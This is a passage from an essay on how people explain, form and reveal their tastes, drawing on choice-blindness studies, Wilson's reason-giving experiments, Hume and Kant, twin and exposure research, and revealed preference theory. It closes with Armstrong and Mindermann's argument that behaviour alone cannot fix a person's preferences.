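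Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people make up their explanations of ordinary choices too. Their results don't establish this, because true and invented explanations can sound alike, but they do mean that an interviewer can't tell the two apart by how sure the person sounds. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

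The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) made similar swaps with jams and teas in a supermarket, and shoppers detected no more than a third of them. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers detected no more than half of the swaps. Other researchers have reported similar results with sounds and things people touch.

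### Noticing and saying nothing

Critics have suspected since at least 2006 that many participants notice the swap and don't mention it. Experimenters usually wait until all the choices are over to ask whether anything seemed odd, and a participant who sees the wrong photograph may be too polite or puzzled to object unprompted. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments, with 41 and 23 people, that tested this by measuring pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The participants chose between pictures on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture on eight of 30 trials. Their pupils widened on the swapped trials whether or not they reported a swap. When the experimenters asked afterwards, participants also identified swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time.

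The researchers consider this conclusive evidence that people detect swaps and keep quiet. That is probably true of many participants, but the evidence isn't conclusive. People's pupils might react to something they haven't consciously noticed, and people who have just learned about a trick may overestimate how much of it they saw at the time. Some comparisons also relied on very few people. In the first experiment, only 11 participants had any swapped trials that they reported neither at the time nor later. That experiment also asked people which photograph others had rated more beautiful in a competition, not which one they liked.

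*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments that people report more swaps when the experimenter seems unreliable. People may find it easier to speak up when a swap looks like a mistake. They may also check more carefully when they don't trust the person handing them the pictures.

The laboratory that discovered the effect has tried to make objecting easier. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) gave 80 people a button labelled "I actually prefer the other face", which let them object without accusing anyone. They hardly ever pressed it when the computer showed the face they had chosen, but they still accepted 77% of the swapped faces. In another condition, the computer made the mouse cursor swerve towards the wrong picture but then showed the face the person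 had wanted, and people rejected it 59% of the time. They seem to have inferred their choice partly from where the cursor went.

It is well established that people often accept a swapped choice and go on to explain why they made it, but how often they fail to notice the swap is still disputed. Most of these preferences were probably slight. Johansson and colleagues had roughly matched the faces in each pair for attractiveness, so a participant who slightly preferred one face lost little by accepting the other. Someone who can't stand coffee would presumably object if given coffee ice cream instead of the vanilla he chose.

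The evidence is mixed on whether accepting the wrong face affects what people like later. Johansson and colleagues (2013) had people choose again between the same faces after a swap. People more often picked the faces they had first rejected, and they rated those faces as more attractive. Vogel and colleagues found no clear shift after ordinary swaps, but did find one when the cursor had swerved.

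### Jams, courses and posters

None of these experiments shows whether giving reasons itself changes a liking, because that requires comparing people who are asked for reasons with people who aren't. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, made this comparison with 49 college students who tasted several brands of strawberry jam. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject, and then everyone rated the jams. *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader extract from a later book by Newell and Shanks, reports how closely the students' ratings matched those of trained experts. The correlation was 0.55 for students who hadn't explained their tastes and 0.11 for those who had, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

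In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses, and Wilson and Schooler compared their choices with how other students had evaluated the courses. The choices of students who analysed their reasons agreed less with the evaluations than the choices of those who did not. The same was true of a further group, who considered every feature of every course. This group tended to see less difference between courses, as if each course's good and bad points had averaged out.

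However, agreement with experts is a strange test of a taste. If a panel preferred vanilla, the stranger wouldn't be wrong to order coffee. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) make the same point about the jams, and in their next experiment they had people judge their own choices.

Forty-three women at the University of Virginia saw five posters. Two were reproductions of paintings, one by Monet and one by Van Gogh. The other three were humorous: a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon, and two photographs of cats with captions such as "Gimme a Break". Twenty-two of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the experimenter threw their answers away. The other 21 wrote about their studies and career plans. The women then rated the posters, and each chose one to take home while nobody was watching.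 Of the 21 who hadn't given reasons, 20 chose a painting, compared with only 14 of the 22 who had.

About 25 days later, a different experimenter telephoned them and reached 40. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up, and planned to keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others were. Both groups had liked their posters equally when they chose them, so the difference must have arisen afterwards.

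### Saying what is easy to say

Wilson and colleagues think that people often can't tell which features of something make them like it. When an experimenter asks for reasons, they mention features that come easily to mind and sound sensible, and these may lead them to a different verdict from the one they started with. Someone who likes a Monet might find it easiest to write that the colours are a bit dull and that a haystack isn't much of a subject. She then begins to think that she doesn't like the painting much, and chooses a picture of a cat for her wall instead. Weeks later, she has forgotten what she wrote and looks at pictures in her usual way again, but she still has the cat picture.

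The women's answers fit this account. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, but their reasons for and against the paintings were more evenly balanced. Yet the women in the other group, who hadn't given reasons, clearly preferred the paintings. So the appeal of the humorous posters was easier to put into words, even though most students didn't find them more appealing. The reasons a woman gave also closely matched her later ratings, with an average correlation of 0.93.

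This match may also come from a wish to look consistent. Newell and Shanks suggest this explanation for the jam tasters, whose ratings also matched their reasons closely. Wilson and colleagues tried to limit this by telling the women that nobody would collect their answers, having them put their ratings in a covered box, and letting them pick a poster in private. A woman might still have wanted to be consistent in her own eyes, but that would be another way for reasons to change a choice.

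Choosing a cat or a balloon instead of a painting may not fully explain the later regret. The women who did so after giving reasons were the least satisfied, but the experimenter reached just six of them. The 14 who gave reasons and still chose a painting were also less satisfied, on average, than women who chose a painting without giving reasons. With so few people, this difference may be chance. Giving reasons may also have pushed some of them from the Monet to the Van Gogh, or analyzing a liking may spoil some of the pleasure, whichever poster a person takes home.

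Wilson and colleagues don't think giving reasons always has these effects. The women who had taken few art courses changed their ratings the most, perhaps because people who know a subject well tend to think of reasons that agree with what they already feel. Some likings are also easy to explain. A person's reasons for liking a can opener, for example, are probably the real ones. Even a false reason does no harm if it supports the feeling the person already has. A woman who loves a painting for its composition but says she loves it for its colours will go on loving it.

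Newell and Shanks also worry that students may have struggled to remember how the earlier jams tasted, because most tasted all five before writing anything. In a first version of the experiment, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', but five is too few to support a conclusion.

People sometimes cite the jam study in support of a much bolder claim, that the unconscious mind makes better decisions than deliberate thought. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues reported that 60% of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after solving anagrams, compared with 25% of those who spent the time thinking about the cars. Many other researchers couldn't reproduce this, and in a Dutch experiment with almost 400 people the distracted group did no better. These failures are strong evidence against Dijksterhuis's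 theory, but they tell us little about the jam and poster studies, because whether anagrams help people choose a car is a separate question from whether writing about a poster can change how much a person likes it.

The change in what people report liking is the better supported of Wilson's findings. He and his collaborators found it with jams, courses and posters, and in several other studies of attitudes. The finding about regret is much less certain, because the evidence in the poster study comes from 40 telephone calls to women at one university. Showing how strong the effect is and whom it affects would take a much larger repeat of that study.

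### Wrong about why

People can be wrong about why they like something and still really like it. The students who blamed the teacher's accent had the wrong explanation, but they did dislike him. Joan might think she loves the smell of rain because rain brought relief on the farm, when she actually loves it more because she has smelled it so often. Familiarity alone can make people fond of things. If a psychologist proved this to her, she could accept it and go on enjoying the smell, because her love of it never depended on her explanation.

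Asking people to explain a liking may change it. Suppose Joan's landlord asks his tenants to write a paragraph about what they want from the yard and then rate his plan to pave it. Joan writes at length about muddy shoes and bicycle storage. She also likes how the yard smells when it rains, but she can't think how to describe that, so she leaves it out. After rereading her paragraph, she gives the plan a high rating. The landlord records her rating correctly and paves the yard, but when she opens her window during the next storm, she is sorry that the smell is gone.

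The landlord might have done better to ask how much she liked the yard as it was before asking her why. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which people who focused on their feelings, without trying to explain them, didn't change their attitudes the way people who gave reasons did. But he should still sometimes ask for reasons. The researchers point out that it may be good to disturb some feelings, such as racial prejudice. And if the man downstairs opposes the paving because he thinks it will flood his flat, the landlord needs to know that so he can have someone check the drains.

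## How far do tastes differ, and where do they come from?

A student who took home the Monet might say that she likes it or that it is beautiful. If her flatmate prefers the picture of the cat, they can argue only about whether the Monet is beautiful. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether anyone could win such an argument.

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume accepts that beauty is a feeling in the observer and not a quality of the object. But he thinks that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton is as absurd as calling a molehill as high as a mountain. He argues that some people are better judges than others, and retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One thinks it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other notices a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied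 and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume's qualified judge has this kind of delicacy, along with good sense, practice, experience in comparing works and freedom from prejudice. He defines the standard of taste as whatever such judges agree on.

The key proves that both men could detect what was in the wine, but not that a hint of leather makes wine worse, and a third man might enjoy it. Hume allows that good judges will sometimes differ because of their temperaments, their ages or the customs of their countries, and he sees no point in arguing with them when they do. Most brute likings seem to be differences of this kind. The man who eats grapefruit pith can taste its bitterness and enjoys it.

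Kant separates liking from judgments of beauty more sharply in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). If a man calls Canary wine agreeable, he should be happy to add "to me". But Kant thinks it would be ridiculous to say that a poem is beautiful "to me", because anyone who calls it beautiful demands that other people agree. Nobody can prove that they should. Kant imagines a man who dislikes a poem while his friend quotes famous critics and lists the rules it obeys. The man will cover his ears, because he can't call the poem beautiful unless he feels the pleasure himself. On Kant's view, Joan needs no proof that the smell of rain is good, because she isn't asking anyone to share her pleasure. The student who calls the Monet beautiful does ask this of her flatmate, even though she can't prove that her flatmate should agree.

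The British philosopher Frank Sibley helps to explain why proof is unavailable. In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), he discusses words such as "graceful", "delicate" and "garish". Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase has pale colours and thin, curving lines, but these features don't guarantee that it is delicate, since another vase with the same features might be insipid. Features can rule out some descriptions, however. A picture painted entirely in pale pastels can't be garish. A critic can also point to a particular line to help someone see the delicacy, much as Kirwin's friend points out the moments to listen for in Beethoven. But Sibley's argument is about describing things, and a person who sees that a vase is delicate may still not care for delicate vases, so even a list of features that guaranteed delicacy wouldn't be enough to determine who will like the vase.

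### Four photographs

None of this tells us how much people's tastes actually differ. Suppose Joan and her neighbour each rate four photographs from 1 to 7.

| Photograph | Joan | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 6 | 6 |
| Orchard | 5 | 3 |
| Factory | 3 | 5 |
| Car park | 2 | 2 |

Both women's ratings average 4. To measure their agreement, we subtract 4 from each rating and, for each place, multiply Joan's result by her neighbour's. The harbour gives 2 × 2 = 4, and the car park gives −2 × −2, also 4. The orchard and the factory give −1 each, because one woman is a point above her average and the other a point below. The total is 6. If the neighbour's ratings had been identical to Joan's, the total would have been 10. Their ratings therefore correlate at 6/10, or 0.6, and shared taste accounts for 60% of the variation.

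The other 40% could be private taste, meaning each woman's own lasting preferences, or it could be chance. To find out, we have to ask them again. If Joan still prefers the orchard a week later and her neighbour still prefers the factory, the difference is private taste. If they have swapped, neither had a settled preference between the two, and only the part of their ratings that they share is stable. A single round of ratings can't separate private taste from chance, so we don't know how much of each is in the remainder that Spangher and colleagues found in judgments of texts.

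We can learn little from a correlation between two people's ratings until we know how consistent each person is. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people who judged the gender of unfamiliar faces matched their own earlier ratings at 0.87 and each other's at 0.79, so their personal standards differed little. When they judged dominance, they matched their own earlier ratings at 0.62 and each other's at only 0.37.

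### Faces

*Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) argues that psychologists misread their own statistics when they wrote, for many years, that people largely agree about which faces are attractive. They relied on Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how closely one group's average ratings would match those of another group of the same size. With enough raters, the averages will match even if individuals hardly agree. For example, 80 people whose ratings correlate at just 0.10 would produce an alpha of 0.90.

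Hönekopp ran three experiments in which people rated the same faces twice, a week apart. In each, 31 to 100 people rated 54 to 77 faces. Two people's ratings typically correlated at 0.3 to 0.4, and a person's own two sets of ratings at a little over 0.7. Private taste made up 44% to 56% of the stable variation in ratings. The share was highest when both the raters and the faces included Asian, Black and white people.

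These figures exclude differences in how generous raters were overall. If Joan's neighbour had given every photograph two points less than Joan did, she might have liked them all less, or she might have been stricter with the scale. Hönekopp found that people who gave higher ratings also tended to look at the faces for longer, so the differences in generosity seem to be partly differences in liking. Counting them entirely as private taste raises its share to between 57% and 65%.

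Private taste's share also depends heavily on which faces people see. When Hönekopp looked only at faces of middling average attractiveness, private taste accounted for 84% of the stable variation, and when he looked only at the most and least attractive faces, it accounted for 35%. The absolute amount of private taste hardly changed. Hönekopp imagines an experiment with just two faces, Leonardo DiCaprio's and George Clooney's, which would get almost the same average rating even though many people would have a firm favourite. Something similar probably happens whenever people choose from a shortlist. Once everyone has ruled out the damp flats, for example, the choice depends largely on private tastes, such as a liking for high ceilings.

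### Landscapes, buildings and paintings

People's tastes are more alike for faces and natural landscapes than for buildings and art. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared tastes in pictures of faces, natural landscapes, building interiors and exteriors, and artworks. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* gives the results as correlations between each person's ratings and the average of everyone else's, which were 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, about 0.4 for architecture and 0.31 for art. Two people usually agree less with each other than with a group's average, because averaging smooths out individual quirks. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, puts the agreement between pairs of people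 at 66% for faces and 8% for art, with landscapes and buildings again in between.

People were about equally consistent with themselves in every category, so carelessness can't explain why they disagreed so much about art. *Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018) also describes a second task, meant to measure wanting rather than liking, in which people had to press keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen. This task produced the same pattern.

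Vessel suggests that people come to value similar features in faces and landscapes because these judgments are more likely to affect everyday decisions, whereas most people lose nothing by having odd tastes in art. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. Hönekopp's finding about middling faces suggests a simpler explanation. If the landscapes ranged from spectacular to dreary while the paintings were all fairly good, people would agree more about the landscapes for that reason alone. Vessel and colleagues partly addressed this with a second experiment on landscapes and the outsides of buildings, which they considered the best matched of their categories. People still agreed more about the landscapes.

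*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) applied Hönekopp's method to 95 women's ratings of 100 faces and 100 abstract artworks. Private taste made up 40% of taste in faces and 75% of taste in abstract art. The researchers asked half of the women to rate the pictures as other people would. This changed the ratings of faces more than those of the artworks, perhaps because the women had little idea what other people like in abstract art.

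So people agree least about art, where they are most inclined to talk about beauty. This makes it hard to find out what is beautiful by taking a vote. It doesn't refute Kant, who thought that a person who calls a painting beautiful demands that others agree without predicting that they will.

### Twins

If private taste is real, something must cause it. Researchers can look for the cause by comparing identical twins, who have almost the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins agree more in their tastes than fraternal twins do, genes probably contribute.

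Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and their colleagues used this method to study preferences for faces. They first tested more than 35,000 volunteers online and then turned to twins, according to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015). *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) reports that genes explained about 22% of the differences in individual preferences. Most of the rest came from personal experiences that even twins in the same family don't share.

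"Personal environment" covers whatever makes identical twins rate faces differently. It might include a first boyfriend, a favourite actor or a particular school friend, but the study doesn't identify which experiences matter. Random error in the ratings also falls into this category, so researchers have to check that people rate the same face similarly when they see it again.

Bignardi and colleagues used data from Germine's twins, who had rated scenes and abstract images as well as faces. Averaged over the three kinds of picture, ratings correlated at 0.64 between identical twins, 0.60 between fraternal twins and 0.54 between unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. Genes therefore make some difference, but identical twins, who share both genes and parents, have only slightly more similar tastes than strangers do.

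The researchers also measured how typical each person's taste was and how high their ratings were overall. Genes accounted for 26% to 41% of the variation in these measures, except that they had no detectable effect on how typical people's taste in abstract images was. These figures are higher than Germine's 22%, but they measure something different, since two people may both have very unusual taste in faces and still not like any of the same ones.

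There is also no single figure for how much genes influence taste. Bignardi and colleagues stress that any estimate holds only for a particular population in a particular environment. Estimates also vary by preference. In *Evidence for Genetic Variation in Human Mate Preferences*, Verweij, Burri and Zietsch (2012) asked twins about the height, hair, skin colour and other physical traits they preferred in a partner. Their estimates of genetic influence ranged from zero to 57%.

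### Seeing things often

Repetition is one kind of experience that researchers have studied closely. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that merely encountering something repeatedly makes people like it more, and he called this the mere exposure effect. Experimenters have found it with polygons, nonsense words, sounds and photographs. The effect can occur even when people don't remember the earlier encounters. In a 1980 experiment by William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc, people preferred shapes they had already seen, although they couldn't recognize them.

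Cutting (2003) tested whether the effect helps explain why some paintings are famous. He took 66 pictures that the painter Gustave Caillebotte had made or collected, most of them by his Impressionist friends, and paired each with a similar picture by the same artist. He and an assistant counted 4,232 reproductions of these pictures in 980 books from Cornell University's libraries. When 166 Cornell students looked at the pairs, they preferred the more often reproduced picture 59% of the time, though they said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures.

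One objection is that publishers print the better pictures more often and the students could see which were better. Cutting answered this by showing some of the pairs to children aged six to nine, who had seen little Impressionist art. They chose the more published picture only 51% of the time. They weren't choosing at random, since the age groups largely agreed and seemed to like bright colours.

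He also tried to change students' tastes. At the start of 21 lectures, he showed a new class a dozen or so pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, the students saw the less published picture of each pair four times and the more published one once. They later chose the more published picture 48% of the time. An earlier class that hadn't seen the slides had chosen it 57% of the time from the same pairs.

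The children are weak evidence against the objection, because Hume would say they lacked the practice to recognise a good painting. The lectures are much better evidence, since the paintings were equally good for both classes. But the students may have been responding to quality as well as to familiarity. Cutting prefers to explain everything by exposure because that is simpler, which isn't a strong reason to think it is true.

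Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, doubted that people come to like everything they see often enough. They repeatedly showed people paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist, and by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". People liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them repeatedly, but this didn't happen with Millais. Meskin and colleagues conclude that exposure helps people notice how good or bad a painting is. Hume would have expected this, because he thought that showy, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal.

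Two painters are too few to establish this, and they differ in subject as well as quality, so people may tire of glowing cottages faster than of Victorian scenes whatever the paintings' merit. Exposure may also strengthen whatever reaction people have at first. Pestonji-Dixon and Graf (2018), in *Mere Exposure Makes Negative Pictures Less Likeable*, found that people rated unpleasant pictures as more repulsive after brief exposures they hadn't consciously noticed. Meskin and colleagues reply that Kinkade's pictures aren't negative in the sense psychologists usually mean.

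A more serious worry is how the researchers chose paintings for a follow-up. *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?* (2013) describes their search for more bad art. They considered the painter Armen Eloyan, but after a while they came to like his paintings, so they dropped him from the experiment. If researchers discard every bad painting that they come to like, they will be left with paintings that people like less the more they see them.

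### What other people like

Other people's choices can also influence what becomes popular. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they wanted. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others into eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so its popularity could develop eight separate times.

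In every world where people could see the download counts, the popular songs got a larger share of the downloads than popular songs did among people who chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the website listed the songs in order of popularity. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the experiment with 2,930 rather different participants and got similar results.

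Downloads are an imperfect measure of liking, though, because someone might download a popular song out of curiosity or never listen to the songs at the bottom of the list. So the experiment is better evidence about how hits arise than about whether other people influence what someone enjoys. It does suggest that a chart is a weaker guide to people's tastes than it seems, because a song may have reached the top partly through early luck.

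### Predicting a taste from a picture

If a person's liking for a painting depended on its colours and shapes, a computer might be able to predict it. A particular person could like pale pictures more often than not, even if Sibley was right that pale colours and thin lines don't guarantee delicacy. In *Aesthetic preference for art can be predicted from a mixture of low- and high-level visual features* (2021), Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues predicted people's ratings of paintings better than chance by weighting and adding simple measurements, such as colour and contrast, and broader features, such as how abstract a painting is.

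Vessel (2023) estimates that 80% to 90% of the variation in aesthetic ratings is individual and unexplained. This fits the earlier correlation of 0.31 between one person's ratings of art and the average of everyone else's, which means that the average accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in that person's ratings. For faces, where the correlation is 0.85, the average accounts for roughly seven tenths.

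Vessel found that people prefer artworks that relate to their own lives, regardless of the artist's skill or the image's features. For example, a woman might love a mediocre painting of a harbour because it reminds her of the one where she learned to sail. A program could not predict this from the painting alone, but a friend who knew about the sailing might.

*Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* reports more success with visual features. Viewers rated the beauty of two films from moment to moment, and models that used only visual features predicted their ratings. The models also worked for viewers and for a film that they hadn't been trained on. But they predicted new viewers' ratings less well for *Loving Vincent*, which consists of animated oil paintings, than for *Home*, a documentary filmed largely from the air. Some of these shared responses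 may begin very early, since *Chromatic and spatial image statistics predict infants’ visual preferences* links measurable features of artworks both to what babies look at and to what adults like. Others seem to develop later. In *The Development of Shared Liking of Representational but not Abstract Art*, four-year-olds hardly agreed with each other about either representational or abstract pictures.

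Programmers who want to predict one person's taste in images usually train a model to estimate the average score people give an image, then adapt it to that person (Chen, Strafforello and colleagues, 2025, *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches*). The average is a good starting point for faces, but it predicts individual taste in abstract art so poorly that the model must learn nearly everything from the person's own ratings.

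### Which tastes last?

Unusual tastes can be as stable as common ones. People in Vessel's experiments rated art about as consistently as they rated faces, although they agreed with one another far less about art. So if Joan loves a painting that all her neighbors dislike, their dislike is no reason to expect her to change her mind next week.

Exposure and other people's choices seem to matter most when the options are close. Cutting's pairs were by the same artist and usually showed similar subjects, and in the music experiment the middling songs moved up and down the rankings the most. Private taste also matters most among close options, as Hönekopp found with middling faces. So we can't tell from a single choice between two similar pictures whether someone has a lasting preference, has seen the chosen picture more often, or just happened to point to it. Asking her again a few weeks later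 would help rule out the last possibility.

It wouldn't rule out the other two, because a taste that comes from exposure can also last. Cutting's students made their choices at least 12 days after last seeing the slides, and up to 84 days after seeing some of them. How long such a liking lasts doesn't settle whether it should count for less because of how it began.

Tastes can also change over periods much longer than a week. Hume thought that a reader's favourite author might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. To test that, a researcher would have to follow the same readers for thirty years.

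## Do people's choices reveal what they like?

Economists have often trusted what people buy more than what they say in ratings, reasons and survey answers. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to study demand using only choices that anyone could observe, without mentioning anything in the buyer's mind. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, explains that buyers were then thought to seek utility, which most economists believed nobody could measure.

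If a buyer takes one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, economists say she has revealed a preference for the basket she took. Samuelson's consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires that she never take the second basket when she can afford the first.

### Three tubs of ice cream

Suppose the stranger from the ice-cream counter has £6 to spend on tubs to take home. The prices change overnight, and he changes his order.

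| Day | Coffee, per tub | Vanilla, per tub | He buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 3 vanilla (£6) | £3 |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 3 coffee (£6) | £3 |

On Monday he bought three tubs of vanilla when three of coffee would have cost half as much, so he revealed a preference for the vanilla. On Tuesday he revealed the opposite preference. If he prefers more ice cream to less, he can't have been indifferent between them. His £6 on Monday would have bought four tubs of coffee and one of vanilla, which is better than three of coffee, and so would also be better than three of vanilla if he liked the two flavours equally.

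*GARP for Kids*, a study that tests children's choices for consistency, treats a similar conflict as proof that the choices weren't rational. That conclusion assumes the chooser's tastes stayed the same. The stranger may have eaten too much vanilla on Monday night and gone off it. Or he may have been in a hurry and picked up the wrong tub, because they look alike. The setting could also matter. He bought the more expensive flavour both times, perhaps because he takes a high price as a sign of quality, or because he was going to dinner with friends and didn't want to look stingy.

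All of these explanations fit the same two receipts, but they lead to different guesses about what he will buy on Wednesday. More receipts would help narrow down the explanations, but only if we assume something about how quickly his tastes change or how often he misreads a label.

With more goods and more days, conflicts can run in a circle, as when someone picks figs over dates, dates over plums and plums over figs. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the work that grew out of a theorem Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. A set of purchases could have come from a buyer maximizing a continuous utility function that rises as he gets more if and only if it contains no such circle with a strict preference in it. Afriat also devised an index of how serious a conflict is. The stranger scores 0.5, which means his purchases are consistent only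 if we suppose he was willing to waste half his money.

A buyer who passes the consistency test may still not like what he buys. A widower who shops from his late wife's list without thinking about it could make consistent choices for years. Afriat's theorem implies that some utility function fits his purchases, but that function might describe her tastes rather than his.

### Manners, principles and mistakes

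People can also fail the test without changing their tastes or making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a dinner guest who would like an apple but takes nothing, because only one is left in the bowl. She would have taken it if the bowl had also held an orange. Another guest would stay for tea, but goes home when his host offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. An economist can make the first guest's choices consistent by treating "the last apple" and "an apple" as different goods, but to know that this distinction matters, he has to know that she cares about manners.

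The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected in *Rational Fools* (1977) that people often act from commitment, doing what they think is right even when something else would suit them better. For example, a woman who loves the taste of veal might never order it because she disapproves of how farmers treat the calves. An observer with a complete record of her dinners would miss this brute liking and conclude that she dislikes veal.

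The philosopher Daniel Hausman would say that she *prefers* not to eat veal. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2024) defines preferences in economics as rankings that include everything a person considers relevant, including principles. Hausman still thinks revealed preference theory is untenable, because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck repeats an example in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would be wrong about what Sam wants to eat next. Sen and Hausman use "preference" differently, but in either sense the woman's orders don't show how veal tastes to her.

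People also have preferences about things they can't choose, such as which lottery ticket wins. Joan can't choose when it rains, and if she opens a window, we have to guess why. *Private and Public Preferences* makes a similar point about politics. Someone who joins a riot against the government shows, trivially, that he would rather riot than not. But he may not want a new government, and may have joined only because he thought it was dangerous to stay out.

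Johanna Thoma, a philosopher of economics, thinks the theory can survive the objection about beliefs (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020). She allows economists to use people's beliefs to describe their options, but not to define preference. Sam's options would then include "what Sam takes to be avocado", and his preference would still be just a pattern in his choices. Economists could predict behaviour without a theory of motives.

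Beck replies that this brings motives back in. Sam has thousands of beliefs about the spoonful in front of him, such as what colour it is and which shelf the jar came from. Thoma's rule is to include a feature if believing the spoonful had it would change Sam's choice. Beck argues that these are just the features Sam's preferences respond to, so an economist who follows the rule is in effect collecting information about his motives. An economist might find the relevant features by trial and error, with no view about why they matter, so Thoma's method may still suit someone who only wants to forecast sales. But it can't help anyone find out what Sam likes, because if a preference is only a pattern of choices, knowing his preferences doesn't settle whether he enjoys what he chooses.

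### Which choices count?

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a way to judge what is better for people from choices that conflict. They count one option as clearly better than a second only if the person never picks the second when both are available. By that rule, the stranger's purchases don't rank coffee and vanilla.

They then allow an economist to discard a choice if separate evidence, for instance from psychology or neuroscience, indicates that the person misunderstood the options. One of their examples is an American tourist in Britain who looks left, steps off the kerb and is hit by a car coming from the right. Stepping off the kerb doesn't show that the tourist wanted to be hit. Similarly, if the shop had put coffee labels on its vanilla tubs on Monday, we could ignore Monday's purchase, and the stranger's remaining choice would favour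 coffee.

This is sensibly cautious, but it leaves many options unranked, and someone has to decide what counts as a misunderstanding. The tourist is an easy case because we already know that people don't want to be run over. We don't already know whether the stranger likes vanilla. If he has a brute liking for it, he has no reasons we could check for errors, so we can discard Monday's purchase only if the labels were wrong, he couldn't see them properly or he wasn't paying attention.

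### Loving the rain and hating it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is never enough to work out what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation, giving higher scores to what the person wants more. The planner turns those scores into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and clumsiness. They then imagine an observer who already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and so would learn nothing from watching further.

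Joan opens the window when it rains. The obvious explanation is that she loves the smell and is reasonably good at getting what she loves. But the same behaviour fits a Joan who hates the smell and is reliably terrible at getting what she wants. To see why, write R for her reward function, p for her planner and π for her behaviour, so that

p(R) = π.

Now define a backwards planner, −p, which takes any set of rewards and acts as the ordinary planner would act on the opposite rewards:

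(−p)(R) = p(−R).

If we give this backwards planner the opposite of Joan's rewards, the two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The Joan who hates rain and plans backwards therefore does exactly what the ordinary Joan does in every situation. Asking her what she likes won't help, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says "I love that smell", her backwards planning may have led her to say the opposite of what she feels.

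Any other reward function also fits the behaviour, since a planner could ignore rewards and simply open the window whenever it rains. This matters if a machine acts on what it infers. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result showing that, however the machine behaves, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

The backwards Joan is a ridiculous theory, and scientists normally reject ridiculous theories by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Turning the program for the ordinary Joan into one for the backwards Joan takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long.

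Preferring simpler explanations may even lead us to worse ones. One is that Joan wants nothing and follows a fixed list of what to do in each situation. Another is that she wants only to do whatever she does. Any explanation of her behaviour must contain enough information to generate that behaviour, and these two contain hardly anything else. A sensible explanation also has to describe where she goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need figures for many such quirks.

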